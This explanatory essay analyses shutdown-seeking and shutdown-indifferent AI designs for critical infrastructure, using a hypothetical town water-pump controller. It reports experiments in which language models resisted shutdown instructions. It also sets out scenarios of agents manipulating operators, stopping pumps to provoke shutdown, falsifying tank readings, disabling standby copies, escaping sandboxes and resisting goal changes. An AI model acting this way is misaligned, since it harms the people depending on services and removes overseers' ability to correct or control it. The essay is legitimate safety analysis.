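# Shutdown-seeking objectives in AI systems that critical infrastructure depends on

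## What shutdown means for an AI system that other people rely on

A shutdown-seeking agent is an AI system whose only or primary final goal is to be shut down. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed building such agents as a safety measure. The agent would do useful work while it was too weak to shut itself down, and if it became dangerously capable, it would use its new abilities to do so. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, compares the design to a valve that opens when pressure reaches a set level.

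The valve comparison works only if nothing bad happens when the valve opens, which is doubtful once people depend on the system. Conitzer briefly raises this worry, describing a very powerful AI that stays contained for a long time while people come to rely on it, "possibly even existentially", and then one day finds a way to switch itself off. The passage does not mention water, electricity or hospitals, and engineers and regulators who write about those services rarely discuss what goal an AI system has. The two literatures developed separately, leaving largely unexamined what a shutdown goal would mean for a town's water supply.

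### Why almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on the world. It reads sensors or files, operates other software, checks the result and picks its next action. Many agents in use in 2026 are large language models connected to tools. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it acts as if it did, which is how *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) interprets such talk. A chess program, for example, acts as if it wants checkmate.

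An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and a means only because it helps with a final goal. If the final goal is to keep a water tank full, running the pumps is a means. Staying switched on is also a means, and it serves nearly any final goal. Conitzer and Thornley both quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine sent for coffee can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody has given it a fear of death.

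In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) breaks the argument that AI agents are likely to avoid shutdown into three steps. First, staying on raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Second, agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves. Third, they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to the move from the first step to the second, because an agent may have several final goals, and one of them might be respect for what people prefer, which counts against resisting them. Nobody can say whether an agent will try to preserve itself without knowing what its goals are and how much each one weighs. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly say that continued operation could become valuable as a means, but that whether it does depends on the system and its constraints.

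The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that most goals give a system *some* reason to stay on, and that claim is enough to make shutdown a design problem.

Thorstad describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding a plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the result, and points out that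 nothing harmful was at stake in the task. Stronger models have since replaced o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the percentages matter less than the finding that ordinary task instructions were enough to produce resistance.

Giving an agent the goal of shutting down does not guarantee that it will, because training can also lead it to treat means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If training leads the agent to find the steps towards shutdown rewarding in themselves, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

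### The shutdown problem

Thornley states the shutdown problem as the task of designing an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

The third condition is included because a useless machine could easily meet the first two. Thornley adds that it matters in practice because, if developers can't build agents that both accept shutdown and do good work, some developers will choose agents that do good work.

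The second condition rules out both preventing and causing the button press. Thornley imagines an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case people press it with some probability, or it can try to prevent the press, which lowers that probability, or try to cause it, which raises it. Thornley calls an agent "shutdown-averse" if it reliably chooses prevention in that situation and "shutdown-seeking" if it reliably chooses to cause the press, and proves theorems suggesting that useful agents will often be one or the other. Designers who give an agent shutdown as its final goal deliberately violate the second condition. They accept that the agent will try to reach the button and rely on controlling how hard the button is to reach.

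In an older and broader formulation by Soares and colleagues in 2015, a *corrigible* agent accepts or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, without manipulating them. As Thorstad restates it, such an agent also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad's own version may be the most useful for a system that runs a public service, because it ties the conditions to particular circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones. For example, a water controller should stop instantly on request when the tank is full and a crew is standing by, but doing so at three in the morning with the tank nearly empty could leave a town without water.

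Formal work has tended to set aside cases where shutdown causes harm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), a mathematical paper on agents that do not resist shutdown, notes that one earlier definition includes the condition that shutting down is never harmful. Its own framework can satisfy this condition by counting as safe only those states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly. This is legitimate in a proof, but in a water network someone has to ensure that shutdown is actually harmless.

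### Three things that can stop

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, defines critical infrastructure as the physical, computer and organisational systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Its main examples are energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. The review adds that these systems tolerate little failure and depend on one another in complicated ways.

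"Shutting down the AI" in such a setting can mean stopping one running agent, such as the process that controls one town's pumps. Copies of it elsewhere carry on, and the operator (the organisation that runs the infrastructure) may be able to start a new one within minutes. The agent may also already have handed work to other software, so stopping it may not stop everything it started. Water Online addresses this problem in the title of *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

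A shutdown can also affect a model that many agents run on. Operators often use a model that a separate company, the provider, runs on its own computers. If the provider withdraws the model or has an outage, every agent built on it can stop at once, even in places with no other connection. Thapa and colleagues count cloud providers and the services that run the models as part of an "AI supply chain", and warn that a compromise there can create a common risk for otherwise unconnected organisations. Conitzer makes a related point about dependence. After a shutdown, people might go back to an earlier, slightly weaker AI. But if the AI found a way to shut itself down because something in the world had changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier versions might now be able to do the same.

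Water service can continue when every AI system is switched off, and it can fail while all of them are running. Thornley's three conditions concern only the agent, so an agent could satisfy all of them while a town has no water.

### Where infrastructure operators use AI in 2026

The clearest case of an AI agent acting directly on infrastructure is in telecoms. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, live in Germany since November 2025, monitors the mobile network during large public events. Geelen explains on the company's site that one component searches public sources for upcoming events, another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, and a third makes changes such as reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. The company built the agent with Gemini 2.5 and several Google cloud services, so the agent depends on an outside provider.

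*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen), a later announcement, reports that the agent triggered over 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February 2026 Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance, of which five reached peak load and needed adjusting. Deutsche Telekom is extending the agent to the Czech Republic and Croatia. It also planned the first production releases of a broader successor, MINDR, for later in 2026. MINDR runs on Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's platform for hosting models. The agent has direct but limited control over the German network, which ran without it until late 2025. Losing it would presumably slow adjustments at crowded events before it caused dropped calls across the country.

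Electric utilities mostly use AI for advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that they use it to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Public accounts seldom specify who hosts the models. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting. The partnership alone does not establish whether the forecasts would stop if Google's service did.

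On September 17, 2026, New York opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities because of concern about dependency, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities there must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether the models are classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). This inventory is a start, but to judge what a shutdown would do, a regulator would also need to know who hosts each model and what takes over when it stops.

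Fraunhofer ITWM's *AI-Driven Optimization of Drinking Water Supply and Energy Use* describes a water-supply project close to the example used below. The German research institute is working with Bodensee-Wasserversorgung, a large long-distance water supplier, and the software company FlowChief to develop a platform for "intelligent control" of pumps and storage. The platform is still in development and uses the partners' own software, and the description doesn't mention a hosted general-purpose model.

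The distinction between advising and controlling is less clear in practice than on paper. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant, fed with corrupted documents, recommends an unsafe switching action. The decision is formally the operator's, but the operator is tired and under time pressure, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. An operator who relies on such advice may also find losing it suddenly harder to handle than the word "advisory" implies.

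No known deployment in infrastructure has a shutdown-seeking goal. Conitzer presents the idea as an unorthodox proposal that needs much more work, and none of the systems above is described as having anything like it. Such a goal would matter in these systems because people depend on them.

### A town's water tank

In a hypothetical town, an AI agent runs the pumps that fill the water tank. The tank is full at 4 m, and supply to the houses fails once the level drops below 1 m. Without pumping, the level falls by 0.5 m an hour, so a full tank can supply the houses for six hours.

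Suppose the agent makes a *sudden stop*, meaning that it ceases to work with no handover, while the tank is full. The *time to harm* is how long after the stop the first serious harm occurs if nothing replaces the agent:

(4 m − 1 m) ÷ 0.5 m per hour = 6 hours.

The town's *fallback*, the people or equipment that take over after a shutdown, is a crew who can run the pumps by hand. Their *takeover time* is how long they need to gain control of the service. A crew that practises regularly takes two hours, when the tank level is still 3 m and nobody in town has noticed anything. A crew that has not practised takes eight hours. Supply fails after six, and the tank is empty by the time the crew has control.

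The agent and its off switch are the same in both cases, but only the practised crew can take over before harm occurs. The agent's goal does not affect how often the crew practises. The starting level also matters. If the agent stops with the tank at 2 m, the time to harm is only two hours, which leaves even the practised crew no spare time. The unpractised crew would need a starting level of 5 m, which is more than the tank can hold.

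This is why turning the agent off does not automatically put the whole service in a *safe state*, meaning one in which no serious harm follows if nothing more is done for a stated time. With the agent off and the tank full, the town is in a safe state for six hours, but not for a day.

Other services allow far less time. An electricity grid has to keep its frequency close to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, and the frequency drifts as soon as generation and consumption differ. If the system correcting that drift stops during a large disturbance, harm follows within seconds. Even a well-practised crew cannot take over that fast, so the fallback has to be automatic and already running.

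### Four positions

Researchers and engineers have proposed four broad approaches to how an AI system should stop. The first is to make shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent with dangerous capabilities switches itself off. The second is to make the agent neutral, so that it will not sacrifice anything to make its own run longer or shorter. The third is to make the agent stop when the people responsible tell it to, which, as Conitzer notes, relies on those people judging well and acting on their judgement. The fourth is to design the service to survive the AI's shutdown, with limits on what the AI may do and a fallback that can take over in time.

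## The case for giving an AI system the goal of being shut down

The proposal goes back to a mathematical result about the death of artificial agents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward, trying to maximize its total reward over time. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

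Martin and colleagues study versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could run. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that no observation arrives because the agent has died. If the probabilities after some action add up to 0.97, the agent's estimated chance of death is 3%.

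They then prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state in which every reward is zero. Nobody has to set these rewards to zero, because a dead agent collects nothing. When all rewards are zero or above, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, if some alternative has a value above zero. When all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can.

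Suppose a pump controller earns 0.9 for every hour with a high tank and 0.4 for every hour with a low one. Subtracting 1 from both gives −0.1 and −0.6. The high tank is still better by 0.5, and in standard reinforcement learning the subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour. But being off is still worth 0, so the subtraction turns it from the worst available outcome into the best.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that giving an agent only negative rewards could serve as a *tripwire*, an arrangement that stops a system once it shows a specified dangerous capability. Designers of a conventional tripwire have to specify a forbidden condition and enforce it against a system that may be clever enough to get around it. An agent with only negative rewards needs no such rule, because once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it has a reason to do so instead of improving itself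 further. Martin and colleagues also warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

### A useless goal behind a locked door

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) developed the idea into a full proposal, using an approach they call "beneficial goal misalignment". Designers give the agent a goal that is of no use to anybody but is easy to define and reach, and they arrange things so that the agent has to do something useful before it can reach that goal. Most other attempts to choose a safe goal for an AI system look for one that matches human goals, which are hard to put into words and hard to achieve.

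One objection is that such an agent would switch itself off immediately. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* dismisses shutdown-seeking agents for this reason, as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson address this with the second half of their design, an "unfriendly environment" that keeps the agent from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability.

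The main example is an agent that might learn to hack. Its designers give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, then lock the button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking cryptographic codes. They offer to open the safe if the agent completes tasks for them. An agent that can't hack has to complete the tasks to be shut down. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so it has no reason to use the skill for anything else.

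Designers can use the same pattern for other capabilities. If they worry that an agent will get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. If a robot might escape from a locked room, they can put a clearly marked shutdown button next door. They can even command the agent not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

Violating Thornley's condition against causing the shutdown button to be pressed is not necessarily a defect. Thorstad omits this condition from his version of the shutdown problem because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

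### Three claimed benefits

Goldstein and Robinson argue first that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Nobody knows how to define "promote human flourishing" precisely, but a designer can define shutdown as the agent's computer use falling below a threshold. Training also looks feasible, since designers can put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the agent a large reward for pressing it. The same goal would work for agents with very different jobs, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips would be little help in designing an agent that runs a business.

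Training could still give the agent the wrong goal. It might come to care about pressing the shutdown button rather than about shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal in more deeply, and point to Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as one way to do this. They also mention that an agent might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down.

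In a water network, the threshold definition counts a shutdown as a complete success if the agent's computer use falls to zero, even if the pumps are stuck in whatever position the agent last chose.

Goldstein and Robinson next argue that the goal of being shut down avoids a problem they call entrenchment. Suppose an agent has the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips and makes them. If it maximises its expected success and never quite rules out having miscounted, it has a reason to keep recounting and making more paperclips, and may eventually compete with people for resources. An agent that has shut down can't keep checking that it succeeded. An agent with this goal is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down because, as Goldstein and Robinson put it, drawing on Descartes, any agent that is thinking can be certain that it exists, and so that it has not yet shut down.

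This covers only what happens after a successful attempt at shutdown. An agent might try to disempower people before attempting shutdown if it judged that a failed attempt could be its last. Goldstein and Robinson reply that disempowering people is itself likely to fail, so a straightforward attempt at shutdown is more likely to work. They add that people who notice such a plan can let the agent shut down. The first point is plausible, but the second assumes that people can manage without the agent, which the town with the unpractised crew cannot do.

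It also matters whether the agent seeks temporary or permanent shutdown. An agent that seeks temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think that an agent seeking permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. But an operator usually wants to restart a failed system quickly, and an agent that seeks permanent shutdown has a reason to make restarting difficult.

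The third benefit Goldstein and Robinson describe, and perhaps the biggest in their view, is that the goal acts as a tripwire. Once an agent has been released, its developers need to know if it acquires dangerous abilities. A shutdown-seeking agent reveals this by switching itself off, so nobody has to watch it directly. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the goal gives the agent a stronger reason to acquire those abilities, since abilities such as hacking are useful for most goals. They would also rather such abilities belong to an agent that will use them only to shut down. They concede that the goal gives little protection against an agent that behaves well in tests in order to get released, or against one whose goals change later.

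### Conitzer's two sandboxes

The safe with a cryptographic lock guards against one capability. Conitzer extends the idea to many capabilities with two nested sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. The agent starts inside the inner sandbox, which its designers make just strong enough that they would begin to worry if the agent got out. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the inner and outer walls. The outer wall is as strong as the designers can make it. The agent works through a narrow interface, such as one that passes only text messages.

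Every dangerous capability needs its own easy way out of the inner sandbox. For unrestricted web access, the designers can set up a public website and tell the agent that a single visit will open the sandbox or shut the agent down directly. For the ability to manipulate people, Conitzer suggests letting the agent out if it solves puzzles about what other people believe and intend. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating someone, or the agent may manipulate someone first.

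The agent's main goal is to shut down, and it has a secondary objective to pursue if it can't. An agent too weak to shut itself down will therefore work on the secondary objective. (In another version, shutdown is the only goal, and the designers promise to shut the agent down in return for reasonable work.) A system may try to avoid setting off conventional tripwires, but a shutdown-seeking agent would want to set off a tripwire that shuts it down.

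The main goal is hard to word. If the goal is to press the button, the agent may find a way to press it and keep running. If the goal is to be shut down, the agent may bring that about in a much worse way, such as blowing up the world, which is Conitzer's example. He suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. He also wants the agent to stop quickly and gracefully, which is hard to specify.

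Conitzer accepts that one of today's language models might waste all its time on escape attempts if somebody implemented the idea crudely. But he thinks designers can arrange things so that, after a short try, the agent does best to give up and get on with its work, at least for a good while. Martin and colleagues give some reason for caution about whether it would give up. They prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its actual course of action won't kill it, because it can never observe its own death. But it may still believe that some action it hasn't tried would be fatal. An agent with a shutdown goal might therefore abandon one escape route only to try another.

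Conitzer raises another worry that he admits may seem fanciful, but it would matter a great deal to an operator with many agents. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should do what it hopes similar agents will do for it. A shutdown-seeking agent might then help other agents shut down before shutting itself down. Conitzer suggests that the goal could specify shutting down without help from other AIs. If that failed, one agent's escape could lead to shutdowns at every pumping station.

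### What would have to be true for the valve to work

Conitzer sketches an informal proof that the arrangement would prevent dangerous AI. It represents an AI system by a list of scores, one for each capability. Take any list *c* that is high enough to be dangerous. The proof assumes that there is a lower list *a*, with a lower score on every capability, for which four things hold:

- (a) Any AI with scores of at least *a* can get out of the inner sandbox.
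- (b) Developers will at some point try an AI with scores *b*, between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- (c) That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
- (d) The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose somebody creates an AI with the dangerous scores *c*. By (b), developers must have tried the weaker system *b* first. By (a), that system could get out, and by (c), it did so and pressed the button. By (d), the developers stopped there, so nobody created an AI with scores *c*, which contradicts the supposition.

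The argument's logic is simple, and Conitzer intends all the difficulty to be in the assumptions. Assumption (a) requires the designers to think of every dangerous capability in advance and build an easier exit for each. If they prepare for hacking and forget persuasion, a persuasive agent may never find an exit. Assumption (b) rules out large jumps in capability between models. Suppose that, on a single scale, an AI can reach an exit at 60 and is dangerous at 80. If one model scores 55 and the next 85, there is no model in between to give warning.

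For (c), the agent must have the goal that its designers meant to give it and act on it without delay. This could fail, in Conitzer's example, if earlier training had taught a model to complete every objective. Given a main goal and a secondary one, the model might put off shutting down until it had finished the secondary one as well as possible. Current models do not reliably stop even when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven models to stop partway through computing tasks, and none complied in every scenario.

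Assumption (d) is about people, and Conitzer asks what developers would do after an agent had shut itself down. Restarting might make sense if they studied the event and learned from it, but if they just strengthened the inner sandbox and tried again, the failsafe would have served little purpose. He fears a race in which competitors become comfortable with bigger and bigger risks.

An operator whose tank is draining would be under even more pressure to restart the agent than a developer facing a competitor. Restarting the same agent behind a stronger barrier might well be the quickest way to get the pumps running again. Assumption (d) is therefore most plausible where nobody needs the agent back the same day.

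In the proof, though, if (b) holds, developers learn during evaluation that a model can escape, before a town depends on it. An agent already running a service would shut down only if the evaluation had missed something or circumstances had since changed, as in Conitzer's scenario, where the escape comes after long dependence. The assumptions that would make the shutdown goal safe for the world would therefore also prevent most shutdowns in the water network, but they are strong assumptions and may not hold.

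Conitzer also asks whether one could prove the more modest claim that adding a shutdown goal to other safety methods can help and never makes anyone less safe, apart from wasting some computing. Developers could still do everything they otherwise would to make the secondary objective safe. They also wouldn't need to foresee every danger, because with luck a capability they had prepared for would emerge first and trigger the shutdown. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, since it doesn't depend on getting everything right. Another drawback, however, for a service that people rely on, is that an agent with a reason to stop may do so when the service needs it. A full assessment would have to weigh this against the danger avoided.

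### Provoking a shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises the best-known objection, which is that an agent that wants people to press its shutdown button has a reason to manipulate them into pressing it. The paper favors an agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two worries about a shutdown-seeking agent manipulating people into switching it off. The manipulation itself could hurt people, and it could work so well that the agent is always off and never useful. Both worries also apply to abilities other than persuasion. For example, an agent that can hack might use that skill to annoy or frighten people until they switch it off.

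An AI system with the goal of being shut down might misbehave so that people will turn it off. Proponents reply that this would show only that somebody had designed its environment badly. Suppose an agent meant to produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones to get itself shut down. People turn it off, then design the next version so that misbehaving earns less reward than doing the job. They can try again because the failure was safe.

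Developers could make misbehaviour less rewarding with a "slow shutdown". They would cut the agent's computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anyone or speed up the process, and keep it there for a time. An agent that expects this may conclude that doing its work is the better route to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that effective environments of this kind are impossible. They doubt anyone could easily show this, though they are less sure about superintelligent agents.

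That reply is reasonable for an agent that makes pictures, but much weaker for one that runs a town's pumps. Neither they nor Conitzer discuss such a case, but the town from the previous section, with its tank full at 4 m, can serve as an example. Suppose the operator has promised to shut the agent down after 30 days of good service. The agent could work for the 30 days, or it could stop pumping and wait for somebody to shut it down.

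If the operator's alarm sounds at 2 m, it sounds after four hours:

(4 m − 2 m) ÷ 0.5 m per hour = 4 hours.

After the operator switches the agent off, the crew has two hours before the level reaches 1 m and supply fails. A practised crew needs exactly two hours. If the agent had stopped suddenly with a full tank, and the crew had known at once, they would have had four hours to spare. The provocation uses up that margin. If the crew needs eight hours, the houses are without water for at least six. If the agent also reported a false tank level, the crew would have even less time.

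Conitzer's sandboxes don't help much with this. Their exits open when an agent acquires a new capability, but a pump controller's job already gives it the power to cause harm by stopping the pumps.

The operator is also in a poor bargaining position. People can normally end a threat from a machine by switching it off, which stops an ordinary machine from achieving its goal. But switching off a shutdown-seeking agent gives it what it demands. If the operator refuses, the pumps stay under the control of an agent that is letting the tank run down.

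A slow shutdown could restore some deterrence. If the agent simply wants to be off as soon as possible, provoking the operator gets it there almost 30 days early, so the slow stage has to last at least that long to make good service the better choice. During that time the agent has too little computing power to run the pumps properly, so somebody else must run them for a month. An operator with a good fallback can make the threat credible, but one without a fallback will want the agent back at full power within hours, and a capable agent would probably know that. A slow shutdown also does nothing to hand the service over.

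The operator might do better to shorten the agent's wait for shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson say that the easiest path to shutdown should be doing what people ask. If the operator ended the agent's run every evening after a day's good work and later started a new one, provoking people into shutting it down could bring shutdown only a few hours sooner. The crew could also take over the pumps during each changeover to stay in practice. This would work only for an agent that cared about ending its present run, because one that wanted to be off permanently would get nothing from a shutdown followed by a restart the next morning.

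The disagreement is over how much harm failures do. Goldstein and Robinson expect developers to learn how to build good environments by watching agents exploit bad ones. Each failure of a picture generator produces some unpleasant pictures, but a failure in the water network may leave people without water for a day, and developers may need to see several failures before they get the environment right.

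### Copies and successors

A shutdown-seeking agent might create other agents that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson imagine telling an agent that it may shut down once it has produced enough paperclips. The agent might build specialised agents to speed up production, and those could be dangerous even if the first agent was not. Conitzer adds that an agent might release further AI systems to make sure its own shutdown had worked.

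Goldstein and Robinson don't think there is a serious risk that a shutdown-seeking agent would build an unsafe agent. An agent that designs another agent faces the same problem as human designers, because its creation might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. It therefore has a reason to make its creation safe, and since a shutdown goal suits any task, they expect it to give its creation one.

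The reply is most convincing while the first agent still needs something from the agent it creates, and less convincing about what happens afterwards. An agent whose only goal is to end its own run has no reason to care how the other agent behaves once that run is over. In the water network, an operator might sensibly refuse to shut the agent down until it had supplied a working replacement controller. The agent would then need a controller good enough to pass the operator's checks, but its goal does not require the controller to have a tripwire, so the operator would have to insist on one.

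The effect of a shutdown goal also depends on what the agent counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that regards all its copies as parts of itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure every copy is off. A smaller version of this problem could arise at an ordinary utility, since many operators would want a second copy on standby in case the first fails. If the running agent counts that copy as itself, its goal gives it a reason to disable the standby before it stops.

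### Staying on for the sake of shutting down

An agent given the goal of being shut down may also never shut down, because training can lead it to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains how with a simple model. In the model, an agent can occasionally reach a state with a large reward. On the way there, it passes through a state with a slightly negative true reward, where it can stay as long as it likes. If training mistakenly gives some credit for being in that halfway state, because good things usually follow from it, the agent may maximise the mistaken reward by staying there for ever. When the large reward is big and rare enough, even a slight mistake of this kind produces the worst possible behaviour.

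In a similar experiment, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to get past a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level, after which the game ended. Its reward function, learned from human feedback, gave credit for getting close, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Shutdown fits the pattern well because an agent can reach it only once and receives no reward afterwards. An agent rewarded for working on the lock of the safe might keep working on it indefinitely. The operator could mistake it for a weak agent that had not yet managed to escape, and would have no warning that the tripwire did not work.

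Neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer answers this objection directly. Martin and colleagues' negative rewards would in principle block it, because if the agent gets a negative reward for every hour it runs, no halfway state can be better than being off. But this works only if the rewards stay below zero. Developers often learn a reward function by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. When the two are equally long, the answers show only how much better one is than the other, and adding the same amount to every reward would not change the answers. Martin and colleagues' result depends on that amount, so the developers would have to set it themselves and check that training had preserved it.

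### Using shutdown-seeking agents only in development

Goldstein and Robinson offer a way to avoid much of this trouble. They describe manipulation as a *safety tax*, meaning usefulness that people give up for safety. If the tax is high, some companies will build agents without the safety measure, and even a few such agents could create serious risks. So they suggest that developers first build shutdown-seeking agents and use them to test the development process. Once developers trust the process, they use it to build agents with other final goals, and deploy those.

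A water company would benefit considerably if the goal of being shut down were confined to agents in laboratory tests. The agent running its pumps would have no built-in reason to let the tank run down or to disable a standby copy. The provocations and escapes would happen in the laboratory, where a failure does little harm and the developers can leave the agent off while they study what happened. This arrangement also fits Conitzer's proof, in which the button-pressing takes place during evaluation.

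The drawback is that the deployed agent has no tripwire, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. If it acquires a dangerous ability after two years in service, perhaps because somebody has connected it to new software, it won't switch itself off. The tests are also evidence about the process rather than the particular agent it produces. That agent has a final goal other than shutdown, so it has the usual reason to stay on, which the shutdown goal had removed.

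An operator could not easily deploy a shutdown-seeking agent and change its goal later. Goldstein and Robinson note that such an agent may resist losing its shutdown goal, because without it the agent would be less likely to shut down. If a water company decided during a drought that it could no longer risk the agent shutting itself down, it might have to replace the agent, and would need someone to run the pumps in the meantime.

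## The case for agents that neither seek nor resist shutdown

An agent that runs a town's pumps can cause trouble if it has a reason to shut down or a reason to stay on. Several researchers have tried to design agents with neither reason. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that minds being destroyed has to deal with the detonator or the person before it turns against people. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, taking over the detonator would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave the detonator alone.

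### Compensating the agent for being switched off

Soares and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility, a number that measures how well its work goes, and a shutdown utility, which measures how well it shuts down. If nobody presses the button, it gets its normal utility. If somebody does, it gets its shutdown utility plus a compensating term:

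compensating term = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody presses.

The term depends on the action the agent is considering, so for every action the two branches have the same expected value.

Suppose a pump controller's expected utility is 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down, and the operator will press the shutdown button with a probability of 30%. Without compensation, the controller's overall expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Interfering with the button would lower its utility from normal work to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%. The controller therefore interferes, because doing so raises its overall expected utility to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

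With compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not the button is pressed, because the compensation term is 10 − 2 = 8. Interfering is worth 9 either way, because the term is then 9 − 2 = 7. The controller now leaves the button alone, and it gains nothing by getting the button pressed. Once somebody has pressed it, the controller can't change the term, so it does best by shutting down.

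A fixed bonus of 8 for being shut down would keep the controller indifferent to the button only while it expected to earn 8 by continuing to run. If that expected reward rose to 15, the controller would have a reason to protect itself from the button, and if it fell to 5, the controller would have a reason to get somebody to press the button.

### No reason to prepare for a stop

The compensation also removes any reason for the agent to look after the button or prepare for its use. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button.

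The pump controller has the same problem. Suppose keeping the manual controls ready for the crew would lower the controller's utility in normal work by 0.1, but would raise its shutdown utility from 2 to 6 by making the handover smoother.

| | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Compensating term | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls not ready | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Manual controls ready | 9.9 | 6 | 3.9 | 9.9 |

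The better the handover, the less compensation the controller gets, which cancels any benefit it would get from preparing. Preparation would therefore only leave the controller worse off, so it skips this step, no matter how badly the handover goes as a result.

The formula has another flaw, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it never will be. An agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10. A pump controller built this way might arrange to be switched off whenever a drought began, when the town would need it most.

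Soares and colleagues admit that the shutdown utility is also hard to write. If an agent is partway through constructing a building, letting go of its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down first might keep part of the agent running for days.

### Being ready for either instruction

In 2016 Taylor proposed a variant called causal indifference, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares with the original. The agent considers two cases, one where someone outside sets the instruction to "carry on" and one where they set it to "shut down". It picks the plan that does best across both, ignoring any effect the plan has on which instruction it gets.

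If the two cases count equally, the pump controller's plan scores 10 + 2 = 12 without preparation and 9.9 + 6 = 15.9 with the manual controls ready, so the controller prepares them. Interfering with the button scores at most 9 + 2 = 11, because making a press less likely adds nothing to the score. According to Carey and Everitt, a causally indifferent agent also avoids creating other agents that can't be shut down, whereas the original kind of indifferent agent may create them.

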